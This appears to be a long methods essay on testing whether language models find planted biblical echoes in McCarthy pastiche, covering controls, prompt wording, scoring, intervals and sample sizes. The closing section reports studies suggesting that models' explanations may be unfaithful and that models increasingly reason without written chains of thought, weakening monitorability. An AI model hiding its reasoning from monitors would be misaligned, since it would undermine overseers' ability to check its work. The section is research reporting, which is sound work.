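A second hypothetical model scores 85% with the echo and 80% without it in McCarthy's style, and 15% with the echo and 10% without it in plain prose. The average effect of the echo is 5 points, the effect of the style is 70, and the interaction is zero. This model is guessing from the author being imitated. A tester who used only McCarthy pastiche with echoes would have seen 90% for the first model and 85% for the second, and thought them about equally good.

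The tester should separately record how often each model names the right verse. In the versions without an echo, this gives the rate of lucky guesses, which should be close to zero for 2 Samuel 14:14 but may be higher for a favourite such as Genesis 2:7. Scores close to 100% can hide an interaction, because the style can't add 30 points to a score of 95%. Subtler echoes would leave more room for a difference.

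### Matching real passages to synthetic ones

Comparing a model's results on synthetic passages with its results on real ones that critics have discussed could show how much recalling scholarship helps the model, but only if the echoes are equally overt in both. In Cameron's experiment, the echoes ranged from a shared number to what may have been whole phrases of a verse.

To match them, the tester can start with the real passage and measure its overlap with the verse. The line from *Stella Maris*, "And the greatest of these I take it is mathematics", has a word overlap of 0.35 with 1 Corinthians 13:13. A synthetic partner could rework another very famous verse, Matthew 6:28, about the lilies that neither toil nor spin:

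> Consider the mules, how they stand. They toil and they dont spin neither.

This also has an overlap of 0.35 and keeps the verse's sentence pattern while changing its subject. Cameron found no scholarship on biblical allusions in *Stella Maris*, so this pair compares an unattested passage with a synthetic one. The tester would add an attested passage that echoes an equally famous verse with a similar overlap.

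If a model does better on the attested passages than on both of the others, it is likely recalling scholarship. If it does equally well on all three, recall probably isn't helping much. If it does better on the unattested passages than on the synthetic ones, that would suggest some other difference, such as the quality of the writing or the model's memory of the novel. Word overlap is a rough measure, so readers should also confirm that the matched echoes seem about equally clear.

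### Inventing the source

All the controls so far use a source that the model has memorised, together with whatever commentary on it was in the training data. The strongest control against memory is to write a new source, show it to the model and plant an echo of it. This is a proposed design, and it might begin with an invented rule such as this:

> The keeper of a well shall lend his rope to whoever asks, and when it comes back he shall not count the knots. A man who counts the knots will find one missing, and after that he draws his water alone.

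The pastiche could then read:

> The Mexican handed back the rope and the old man hung it on the saddle without looking at it. You aint going to check it? the boy said. I'd as soon have company, the old man said.

The old man follows the rule, and his reply makes sense only to someone who knows that the man who counts the knots ends up alone. No model has read the rule before, so none can recall scholarship about it, recognise it from training or associate it with McCarthy. A good answer has to come from the two texts and the model's general knowledge of how stories work.

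The tester should show the model about ten invented rules of similar length and ask which of them, if any, the passage reworks, because showing only one source would give away that there is an echo. Several of the rules should mention ropes or wells, so that the model can't find the right one by matching a noun. Some passages should rework none of the rules. The model should also have to explain how the passage reworks the rule, because choosing the right one may still take little more than matching words. Before the test, readers should check that the rules don't resemble real proverbs.

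Umphrey and colleagues ran a similar test with a new passage but a real source. They had a language model help write a Greek parable about a fish and a tree, using motifs from Matthew 7, and showed Claude both texts. Claude found the fruit-bearing tree, the fish and the likeness between deep roots and a foundation of rock. It also listed the Greek word for "good" as rare, though the word appears 101 times in the New Testament. Umphrey and colleagues concluded that models can find such connections without prior knowledge. But Claude had probably memorised Matthew 7 and a good deal of commentary on it, and they tested only one such parable.

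Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, removed prior knowledge more thoroughly, though for facts and not literature. They generated two matching collections of encyclopedia-like documents, one with real names, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Toronto, and the other with those names replaced by invented ones, such as Caleb Ardent and Metrovale. They asked questions that required combining facts from several documents. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real names and almost zero on the invented ones. When the models received the necessary documents among some irrelevant ones, they did at least as well on the invented names as on the real ones. Gu and colleagues think the models' memories of the real people and places sometimes interfered.

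A literary test could make the same comparison by showing or leaving out both kinds of source. These scores are also invented:

| Source | Shown to the model | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Real verses | 85% | 60% |
| Invented rules | 75% | 0% |

With the sources shown, the model does 10 points better on the real verses than on the pastiche. Gu and colleagues call this kind of difference the knowledge advantage gap. Here it would estimate how much the model's memory of the verses and their commentary helps, if the echoes in both sets are equally difficult. Equal difficulty is harder to arrange here than in *SynthWorlds*, where the two collections match sentence for sentence.

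The model scores 25 points lower without the real verses. Part of the drop comes from the difficulty of recalling the right verse, and part from having to choose from the whole Bible instead of a list of ten. The zero is a check on the test. A model can't identify a rule it has never seen, so its only right answer is that it doesn't recognise a source. If it described the rule about the knots, the tester would know that the rule had leaked or was less original than it seemed.

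### Wording the question

Asking for "biblical allusions" reveals what sort of answer is expected. Cameron's "literary or biblical allusions" is less leading but still names the right source. Even a question that doesn't mention the Bible can assume too much, as "Which earlier text does this passage rework?" presupposes that there is one.

Models can be poor at challenging such assumptions. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on 25 falsehoods. When a question assumed the falsehood, such as how many inhabitants "London, capital of France" has, the model went along with it 18 times. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model made three errors. Larger models may do better, but a tester has no reason to rely on that.

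An explicit option to answer "none" also helps. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) asked models to classify 80 neutral texts. Without a "benign" category, they produced false positives 84% of the time. Adding the category reduced this to 60%, which is still high. Requiring the model to quote its evidence is another safeguard. In the pun study by Zangari and Marcuzzo, prompts that required models to identify the words behind the pun produced fewer false claims on the sentences with stock phrasing.

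A reasonable main prompt would therefore be:

> Does this passage rework a particular passage of an earlier text? If it does, name the earlier passage, quote the words that point to it and explain what has changed. If it does not, answer "none".

To measure how much the wording matters, the tester can borrow a design from *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025). That study asked models whether one statement followed from another, and changed only the instruction about what to focus on. The statements, permitted answers and output format stayed the same. For planted echoes, the tester could change only the opening question:

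- "Does this passage rework a particular passage of the Bible?" measures the effect of naming the source.
- "Which earlier passage does this rework?" measures the effect of assuming an echo.
- "What earlier passages could this echo?" measures the effect of asking for possibilities.

The last version should draw out more guesses, which could be useful with a cautious model like Sonnet 4.5. But almost any passage could echo something, so an answer to a "could" question is weaker evidence that the model found an echo.

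Every version of the prompt should be tested on the null passages and decoys as well as the echoes. If a new wording raises hits from 60% to 80% and false claims from 5% to 25%, the main change is that the model names sources more often. If hits rise by the same amount but false claims stay at 5%, the model is detecting echoes better. Werner and Reiter's expert prompt could have had either effect.

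Each passage also needs its own conversation, since earlier questions can affect later answers. In *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature*, Poibeau (2024) asked ChatGPT to find references to Greek myth in particular novels without giving it the text, and it usually made up passages. NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, was better at reporting when it found nothing, but after a few similar requests it also began to invent examples.

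## Running the test, scoring the answers and choosing the sample size

It's best to decide what counts as a right answer and how many passages to use before running the test. A tester who already knows that a favourite model hedged on six passages will find it hard to judge fairly whether hedges should count. The advice on running and scoring rests mostly on reasoning, and the studies cited in support are of other kinds of test. The statistical methods are standard.

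### The running procedure

1. Write down the passages, accepted answers, prompt, scoring rule and planned comparisons, and date the file.
2. Turn off web search and other tools. The pastiche isn't online, but the KJV is, and a model that can search for "water spilt on the ground" doesn't need to remember 2 Samuel.
3. Record the exact model version, the date and all settings.
4. Run every passage several times, each time in a new conversation.
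5. Shuffle the order, so that echoes, decoys and null passages are mixed throughout the run.
6. Save every raw answer, including refusals, blanks and anything a filter blocked.

Sunkavalli, who tested twelve models as essay markers, set the hypotheses and decision rules in advance and listed every later change. One planned comparison suggested that an overall impression of an essay influenced the models' marks for separate skills more than it influenced human marks. An extra check, on essays that both models and humans had marked, suggested the opposite. Sunkavalli admits that the check might not have happened if the planned comparison had given the opposite result. Without the dated plan, readers couldn't have told which comparison came first.

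Shuffling matters even when every passage has its own conversation, because the model can change during the test. In Sunkavalli's study, a provider withdrew one model after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it reached the English ones. If a tester runs all the null passages last, a change like this could look like a difference between types of passage. Sunkavalli also had every model mark the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study. A tester could do the same with a few passages kept out of the main score.

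Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary. Setting the temperature to 0 mostly hides this variation. A model that names the verse in 60% of runs at its normal setting may name it every time at 0, and it may always miss a passage it normally gets right in 40% of runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Miller also calculates how much it helps to repeat each question, assuming that the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one run, four runs of each question halve the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error). No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

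### Blocked answers and second attempts

Missing answers can change which model scores higher. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on expert-written questions about language and literature. One of them, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, produced no readable answer in 35.5% of its attempts. Counting these as zero gave it 19.3%, well below the 27.9% of its sister model, Instruct. Excluding them gave it 29.8%, slightly above Instruct's 28.3% on the same questions. The tester should report both scores, since a missing answer is little evidence of whether the model could find the echo.

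A model may respond to a passage about death with crisis advice. GPT-5.6 Sol did this when Foster and colleagues asked it about Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, which it treated as a possible sign of suicidal intent. An old man at a graveside saying "We must needs die" could prompt a similar response.

If a tester retries a blocked passage with a changed prompt, they should score the second answer separately. In Cameron's experiment, Gemini got one of its four planted hits on a retry, after Cameron told it to paraphrase. This raised the three models' combined score from 11 out of 12 to 12 out of 12. But the instruction to paraphrase suggests that the passage contains something to paraphrase. Retries also give some passages an extra chance, probably the most overt ones, since those are most likely to trigger a recitation filter. To learn what the paraphrase instruction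 does, a tester should use it on every passage, including the null ones.

### A rubric in four parts

A single combined score would hide whether a model named only the Bible, named the verse, or also explained how the passage uses the verse. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the answers to Foster and colleagues' literary questions an average of 84% for relevance, but only 37% for accuracy and 28% for covering the points in the expert's answer.

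This rubric uses the inverted echo of 2 Samuel 14:14, in which the old man wrings the spilt water back into the pail and says "Dont nobody need to die":

| Part | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source work | Names no source, or the wrong one | Says the passage sounds biblical | Names the Bible as the source |
| Passage | Names no passage, or the wrong one | Describes the woman's plea to David but doesn't give the verse | Names 2 Samuel 14:14 or another answer accepted in advance |
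| Shared words | Quotes nothing relevant | Quotes some of the words but misquotes the verse | Matches "spilt" and "gathered it up again" to the verse |
| Change | Says only that the passage "subverts" scripture | Notices that the water goes back into the pail | Explains that the old man is denying what the woman says about death |

The main hit rate should count only answers that score 2 points for the passage. Naming the Bible is too easy, because a model can guess it from McCarthy's style. The last row follows Foster and colleagues' rule for partly correct answers, which gave no credit for mentioning irony without explaining the ironic meaning. Such an explanation may be the hardest part, since human scorers gave none of the 17 models any credit for explaining how the chatbot style changed Hamlet's speech.

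The rule also has to cover echoes with several sources. Kovács and colleagues counted a reference as found if a program returned any verse of the right passage, but treated separate sources as separate cases. For a planted echo, finding any one of several parallel verses should be enough. If the writer deliberately combined two sources, as McCarthy does with the loaves and the clothing in *Suttree*, the tester should score each one separately.

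### Hedges and unexpected sources

Under Cameron's definitions, a hedged hit earns half a point, but a hedged claim on a null passage isn't a false positive. A model could therefore attach "possibly" to every suggestion and get half points without risking a false positive. To prevent this, a hedged claim on a null passage should count as half a false positive. It's also useful to score the test twice, once counting only firm answers and once counting hedged ones too.

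A model may also name a plausible source that nobody planted. For the phrase "risen from the dead" in Blixen, the editor cites Matthew 28, but Kovács and colleagues' trained encoder ranked Acts 13:30 first. A literary scholar accepted that verse as relevant too, because both passages are about Christ's resurrection. In a planted-echo test, such an answer isn't a hit, since it doesn't show that the model found the planted verse, but it may still be valid. The tester can record it separately and have readers judge it, as with sources that models name for null passages, and count it as wrong if they reject it.

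### When a model lists ten verses

Longer lists of guesses produce more hits. The best word-matching program that Kovács and colleagues tested ranked the right verse first for 18% of Blixen's references and in the top ten for 36.5%. The second figure is higher only because it counts nine more guesses per reference.

Suppose two models read 40 passages with planted echoes. One names a single verse each time, and the other always names ten. These numbers are invented:

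| | One verse per passage | Ten verses per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted verse anywhere in the answer | 24 of 40 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Planted verse named first | 24 of 40 (60%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Wrong verses named | 16 | 368 |
| Hits minus 0.1 for each wrong verse | 22.4 | −4.8 |

If any mention counts, the model with the long lists leads by 20 points. If only the first verse counts, it trails by 10, and with the penalty its score is below zero. When each wrong verse is penalised by 0.1, adding another verse raises the expected score only if that verse has a better than one in eleven chance of being right.

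A cap on the number of guesses is simpler to explain and doesn't require choosing a penalty. The prompt can ask for the single most likely passage, with up to two alternatives that don't count towards the main score. If the prompt invited a list, the tester shouldn't apply a cap afterwards, because the model had no reason to put its best guess first.

### Human scorers and model scorers

Two people should score each answer without knowing which model wrote it. Foster and colleagues' scorers could see the models' names, and only one scored each answer, so nobody could measure how often scorers agreed. Checking the verse an answer names takes almost no judgement, but scorers are more likely to disagree about the explanation of the change, so the tester should report agreement separately for each part of the rubric.

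A model can score thousands of answers cheaply, but it may reward a fluent explanation that is wrong. One of Foster and colleagues' questions was about a joke in which Jane asks Rob where he got a gardener's number, and he replies as if she meant his shirt. The joke works because a striking piece of clothing can be called a "number". GPT-OSS 120B missed this and explained the joke by inventing a vinyl record with a song about a gardener. When other models scored this explanation, Qwen3 14B gave it full marks and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it zero.

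Model scorers also differ in how harsh they are. The twelve in Sunkavalli's study had similar correlations with human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Averaging repeated marks from one model made them more consistent but didn't remove this bias. A tester who uses a model scorer can take several precautions:

- Have people score 50 or so of the same answers, and compare the results. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays marked by people were enough to correct most of the correctable error.
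- Include some well-written answers with false explanations, to see whether the scorer catches them.
- Score each part of the rubric in a separate request. In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models, this roughly halved the influence of a general impression on the separate marks.
- Keep a fixed set of answers and score it again whenever the scorer's version changes. A set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, the largest of which moved marks by 133 points.
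- Use a scorer from a different company than the model under test, and remove model names everywhere, including from file names. Foster and colleagues left them in the record labels that Sol received.

Using a panel of model scorers helps less than using the same number of independent scorers would. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences related to each other. They shared so many mistakes that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. The best single model beat the panel's majority vote on two of three datasets, and the two were nearly level on the third.

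### What four out of four can show

Cameron's models found every planted echo, but each was tested on only four. The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate *p* on *n* items is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With four successes in four, *p* is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though four passages are too few to be certain of the true success rate.

An exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval avoids this problem. When a model gets every item right, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the success rate that would produce that result 2.5% of the time. For four items, this is 0.025^(1/4), or 39.8%. A model that found 40% of echoes of this kind would get all four right about once in 40 tests.

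| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 hits in 4 planted echoes | 40% to 100% |
| 12 hits in 12, if all were independent | 74% to 100% |
| 0 false positives in 3 null passages | 0% to 71% |
| 0 false positives in 9, if all were independent | 0% to 34% |

The result on the null passages is especially weak evidence. A model that invented a source for 70% of null passages would have a 2.7% chance of inventing none for all three. If GPT-5's hedged suggestion counts as a false positive, the upper bound on its false-positive rate rises from 71% to 91%.

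In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated tests. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual standard error when samples are large. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on that standard error contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals wider than necessary and prefer either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that initially treats all success rates as equally likely. For a score of four out of four, these give lower bounds of 51% and 48% respectively. Miller recommends the usual standard error for tests with many questions, but few planted-echo tests will be that large.

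All these intervals apply only to echoes like the ones in the test, so Cameron's results put no lower bound on how often the models would find subtler echoes.

### Three models are not three separate tests

The 74% bound assumes that the models' twelve answers are independent, meaning that GPT-5's success on the sparrow passage is no evidence of how Gemini will do on it. But an overt echo of a famous verse is likely to be easy for all three models.

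Kohli uses a standard formula to convert correlated answers into an effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Here *k* is the number of answers to each item and φ is the average correlation between them. Kohli's nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. For Cameron's experiment, *k* is 3 and there are four planted echoes, so the effective number of results is 4 × 3 / (1 + 2φ):

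| Correlation between models | Effective number of results | Approximate lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12 | 74% |
| 0.39, as in Kohli's study | 6.7 | 58% |
| 0.77, as in a forecasting study | 4.7 | 46% |
| 1 (always the same result) | 4 | 40% |

The forecasting figure comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Either correlation could be wrong for literary echoes, and Cameron's results can't be used to estimate a better one because the three models made no errors. There is some reason to expect a high correlation among leading models, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

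Results from repeated runs of one passage are correlated too, as are results from passages that share a scene or a verse. Statisticians call a group of correlated results a cluster. If a tester writes 19 scenes in four versions each, and results within a scene have a correlation of 0.3, the 76 passages estimate the overall hit rate only as precisely as 76 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), or 40, independent passages would. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each text. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

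The simplest remedy is to average all the answers to a passage, across runs and models, and treat that average as one result. If passages share a scene, the tester can average by scene instead. Another remedy is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the results. It should draw whole clusters rather than individual answers. It doesn't help with a perfect score, because if all four results are hits, every new sample is also four hits and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with clusters and found that only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters gave accurate intervals at every size. They provide code for it.

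### How many passages to write

A comparison between types of passage needs far more items than Cameron used. Its power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two separate groups with true hit rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an average of *p̄*, the number of passages needed in each group is approximately:

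*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose a model finds 95% of attested echoes and 80% of synthetic ones. The average is 87.5%, and the formula gives (0.917 + 0.383)² / 0.0225, or 75.1, so each group needs 76 passages. Cameron suggests 30 to 50 of each type:

| True hit rates | Passages per group for 80% power | Power with 30 per group | Power with 50 per group |
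|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | 76 | 42% | 62% |
| 95% and 70% | 36 | 73% | 92% |

His suggestion is therefore about right for a difference of 25 points but too small for one of 15, which a tester with 30 passages per group would miss more often than not. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method that suits small numbers of misses, needs about 43 passages per group instead of 36 for the 25-point difference, and 88 instead of 76 for the 15-point one.

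These numbers apply to one model. Testing three models on 26 passages each is not a substitute for testing one model on 76, for the reasons above. It should be possible to find enough real passages for McCarthy, since Cameron's catalogue has more than 100 documented allusions and more than 100 undocumented ones, though not all will have a suitable synthetic partner.

The number of null passages needs a separate calculation. If a model makes no false positives, it takes 36 null passages to bring the upper bound on its false-positive rate below 10%, and 72 to bring it below 5%.

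### Saving passages with matched pairs

Matching each real passage to a synthetic one with a similar echo can reduce the number of passages needed, because a difficult verse should lower the score on both. The comparison then depends on the pairs where the model finds only one of the two echoes. McNemar's test compares how often it finds only the real passage's echo with how often it finds only the synthetic passage's.

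In this invented example, the hit rates are again 95% and 80%:

| | Synthetic echo found | Synthetic echo missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attested echo found** | 79% of pairs | 16% of pairs |
| **Attested echo missed** | 1% of pairs | 4% of pairs |

With results differing in 17% of pairs, about 57 pairs (114 passages) give 80% power, whereas two separate groups would need 76 passages each, 38 more in total. If the results within a pair were independent, the test would need 78 pairs and matching would save nothing. Even if the model never missed an attested echo after finding its synthetic partner, the test would need 50 pairs. A small pilot would show how often the results differ.

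The same method applies when comparing two models on the same passages, or one model on two versions of a scene. Running each passage several times can also help detect smaller differences. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to under 8. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles paired results and repeated runs.

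### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d-prime

A model that reports an echo everywhere will have a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory, which researchers also use to study human perception, combines two measures to deal with this:

- The **hit rate** is the share of passages with an echo in which the model reports one.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of passages without an echo in which the model reports one.

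For this calculation, any claimed source, right or wrong, counts as a report, so that the two rates measure the same behaviour. The share of answers that name the right verse is a separate score.

The sensitivity index, d-prime, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate). The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d-prime of zero means the model reports echoes equally often whether or not they are there.

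The first of the two invented models in the style and echo comparison reported a biblical source in 90% of McCarthy pastiche passages with an echo and 20% of those without. Since *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, its d-prime is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The second model's rates were 85% and 80%, so its d-prime is 0.19.

D-prime can also show whether a new prompt improves detection. In the earlier example of a reworded prompt, hits rose from 60% to 80% and false claims from 5% to 25%. This lowers d-prime from 1.90 to 1.52, so the model is worse at telling echoes from ordinary prose with the reworded prompt.

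Very small tests are a problem here too, because *z* is infinite at rates of 0% and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of passages of each type. One of Cameron's models, with four hits in four and no false alarms in three, would have corrected rates of 90% and 12.5%, and a d-prime of 2.43. A model with 40 hits in 40 and no false alarms in 30 would get 4.39. Both have perfect scores, so the difference comes entirely from the number of passages.

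## What a given pattern of scores shows

Scoring gives five numbers for each model. Three are hit rates, the shares of attested, unattested and synthetic passages for which the model named the right verse. The other two are the shares of null passages and decoys for which it named a source that isn't there. The table shows which routes each of the main patterns supports or counts against. It is based on reasoning and assumes that the model knows the sources, that the echoes in the first three groups are about equally overt, and that the test has enough passages.

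| Attested | Unattested | Synthetic | Null | Decoy | Supports | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | Low | Low | Source recognition, with or without cross-textual analysis | Scholarship recall or author association as the only route |
| High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Scholarship recall | Source recognition and cross-textual analysis |
| High | High | Low | Low | Low | Memory of the novels and of writing about them | Source recognition as the main route |
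| Low | Low | High | Low | Low | Source recognition, with help from something peculiar to the new passages | Scholarship recall |
| High | High | High | Low | High | Source recognition, plus a habit of mistaking biblical phrasing for a source | The author's style as the trigger |
| Low | Low | Low | High | High | Author association | The other three routes |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | None | All four, for echoes this subtle |

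If a model does well on all the real passages but badly on the new ones, its success on the unattested passages may come from learned criticism rather than analysis. Critics can have written about a passage without mentioning the echo. Cameron notes that the critic Petra Mundik interprets the dream in *All the Pretty Horses* through Gnosticism and doesn't connect it to Jeremiah. A model that has learned such criticism has more help with the dream than with a new passage.

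Cameron's results are closest to the top row. But he used no decoys, so the results could also come from a model that often mistakes biblical phrasing for a source. Even results that matched the top row perfectly would not separate source recognition from cross-textual analysis.

### What success on a new passage rules out

Cameron uses a method he calls "rational inquisition", in which he asks whether a model's successes and failures fit the mechanism he supposes it uses. The first part of his argument is sound, since no commentary can have existed on passages written minutes before the test. A single hit would be enough to show that a model can find an echo without such commentary, as long as the hit wasn't a lucky guess and the writing model hadn't reproduced an existing passage.

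Cameron also takes the hits as evidence of analysis, but a likelihood ratio shows how little they favour it over simple recognition. This ratio divides the probability of a result under one explanation by its probability under another, so a ratio near 1 means that the result hardly favours either. The hit rates here are invented, but they suit overt echoes of famous verses:

| How the model finds the verse | Chance of one hit | Chance of four hits in four |
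|---|---|---|
| Cross-textual analysis | 97% | 88.5% |
| Source recognition alone | 95% | 81.5% |
| Scholarship recall, so it can only guess | 10% | 0.01% |

Four hits are about 8,150 times as likely under source recognition as under scholarship recall (0.815 / 0.0001), but only 1.09 times as likely under cross-textual analysis as under source recognition (0.885 / 0.815). A tester who thought analysis and source recognition equally likely before the test should now give analysis a probability of 52%.

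Adding similar passages would barely help. Forty hits in forty passages would raise the ratio to only 2.3, and even that depends on the example's assumption that analysis succeeds slightly more often than recall. If both succeed 95% of the time, the ratio stays at 1 however many passages the tester writes.

Harder echoes would help much more. Suppose that for echoes that keep only an image, analysis succeeds 60% of the time and recognition 20%. Finding all four out of four such echoes would then favour analysis by 0.6⁴ / 0.2⁴, or 81 to 1.

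### Why the new passages scored higher

Cameron's argument rests on scores being higher for synthetic passages than for attested ones, and it works only if the echoes in both are equally hard to find.

From the wording alone, a hypothetical model finds 95% of overt echoes and 50% of subtle ones. When it misses a subtle echo in an attested passage, it recalls a critic's reading 40% of the time. It therefore scores 50% + (0.4 × 50%) = 70% on subtle attested passages and 95% on overt synthetic ones. Recall adds 20 points to the attested score, but the synthetic score is still 25 points higher.

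Something similar could have happened in the McCarthy experiment, where the planted echoes came from famous verses and were probably more overt than some of the attested ones. The Blixen results for plain word matching show that overtness can have an effect this large.

### The stopped clocks

The miss on "the clocks stopped at 1:17" is better evidence against recall than the order of the scores is, because a model recalling the critics' work could have repeated their reading of the time as a chapter and verse.

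A model can leave out a reading that it is able to recall. Cameron's prompt discouraged doubtful answers, so a model might have omitted the link to Revelation because a number seemed too weak a connection, even if it could recall the critics' reading.

Asking the model directly about the scholarship, as in the earlier memory check, would help to settle this. If GPT-5 had learned the reading, its miss would suggest that being given a passage doesn't reliably prompt it to recall or report the criticism. If it hadn't, it had nothing to recall, and the miss would be no evidence about the other attested passages, whose readings it may have learned.

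It also isn't surprising that the miss fell among the attested passages. Three of the seven passages were attested and four were synthetic, so if exactly one was too hard for the models for reasons unrelated to scholarship, it would be an attested one 43% of the time. That three models struggled with it doesn't change this much, since a passage that is hard for one model is likely to be hard for the others.

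### Using both routes

A model that finds echoes in new passages may still use scholarship when it reads old ones. Suppose a model recognises 80% of echoes from their wording and also recalls a critic's reading of half the attested passages. If the two are independent, it will find 80% of the synthetic echoes and 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 90% of equally overt attested ones.

Now suppose the echoes are so overt that the model recognises 98% of them. It will score 98% on the pastiche and 99% on the real texts, although it remembers just as much criticism as before. Few testers could write enough passages to detect a difference of one point. If the model scores perfectly on the pastiche, the comparison cannot measure how much recall helps.

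To test whether recalled criticism raised his pipeline's detection rates for McCarthy, Cameron would therefore need planted echoes subtle enough that the models miss some.

### What the null passages and the sparrow add

The null results, though few, are good evidence that the models were not guessing from McCarthy's style. The hits on the synthetic passages also required more than a guess. The style might suggest Matthew, the book of the Bible that McCarthy uses most, but it would not show which of Matthew's 1,071 verses a passage echoed. Style could still have narrowed the search.

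GPT-5's remark that the numbered hairs had moved from people to sparrows is the best evidence against the view that the models only recognised the words. Suppose a model that compares the texts volunteers a correct, specific description of a change 30% of the time, and one that only recognises the verse produces an equally specific remark by luck 2% of the time. GPT-5's remark would then favour comparison by a likelihood ratio of 15 to 1, far more strongly than the four hits do. Sonnet's phrase "ironic inversion" is weaker evidence because it would suit many modern uses of scripture. If a model that only recognised the verse would write something like it 10% of the time, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1.

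These numbers are also invented, and both remarks are about one passage. The remarks are good evidence that GPT-5, and perhaps Sonnet, compared that passage with Matthew, but much weaker evidence that models usually make such comparisons.

### How far an explanation reveals the process

GPT-5 could be right about the sparrows without having found the verse in Matthew by comparing the texts. Anyone with a Bible can check the remark, but it is harder to establish how the model arrived at Matthew, and researchers disagree about how much a model's own explanation helps.

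*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), argues that models' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible but "questionably faithful", meaning that they may not match how the model reached its answer. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes everything else, without access to a record of its own processing. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. In a planted-echo test, asking what has changed may lead a model to compare texts when it would otherwise only have named the verse. The results then show what the model can do on request, which may be more than it does when asked only for allusions.

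Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating explanations as arguments that people can evaluate. This suits literary criticism, because readers can judge a claim about sparrows against the two texts, whatever process produced the claim.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found more reason to trust explanations. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a slightly different question, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

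(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a vehicle would go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

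None of these tasks was literary. The results suggest that a model's account of how it found an echo is useful, but can't establish whether it analysed a particular passage or recalled scholarship about it.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. A tester could look there for signs of comparison, but newer models can do a lot of work without writing it down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas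 the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, gives a similar range of about 15 to 40 minutes across a wider set of tasks. The estimate is rough because Astra scored almost perfectly on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the calculation had to assume that it would fail some longer ones. Astra's performance also varied by task, as it followed chains of ten lookups without a mistake but got only 24% on crosswords.

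Comparing two sentences about sparrows should take a person much less than 40 minutes. If a model names Matthew and its written reasoning contains no comparison, it may still have made one. Models will probably keep getting better at unwritten reasoning, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability grows as their basic training improves.

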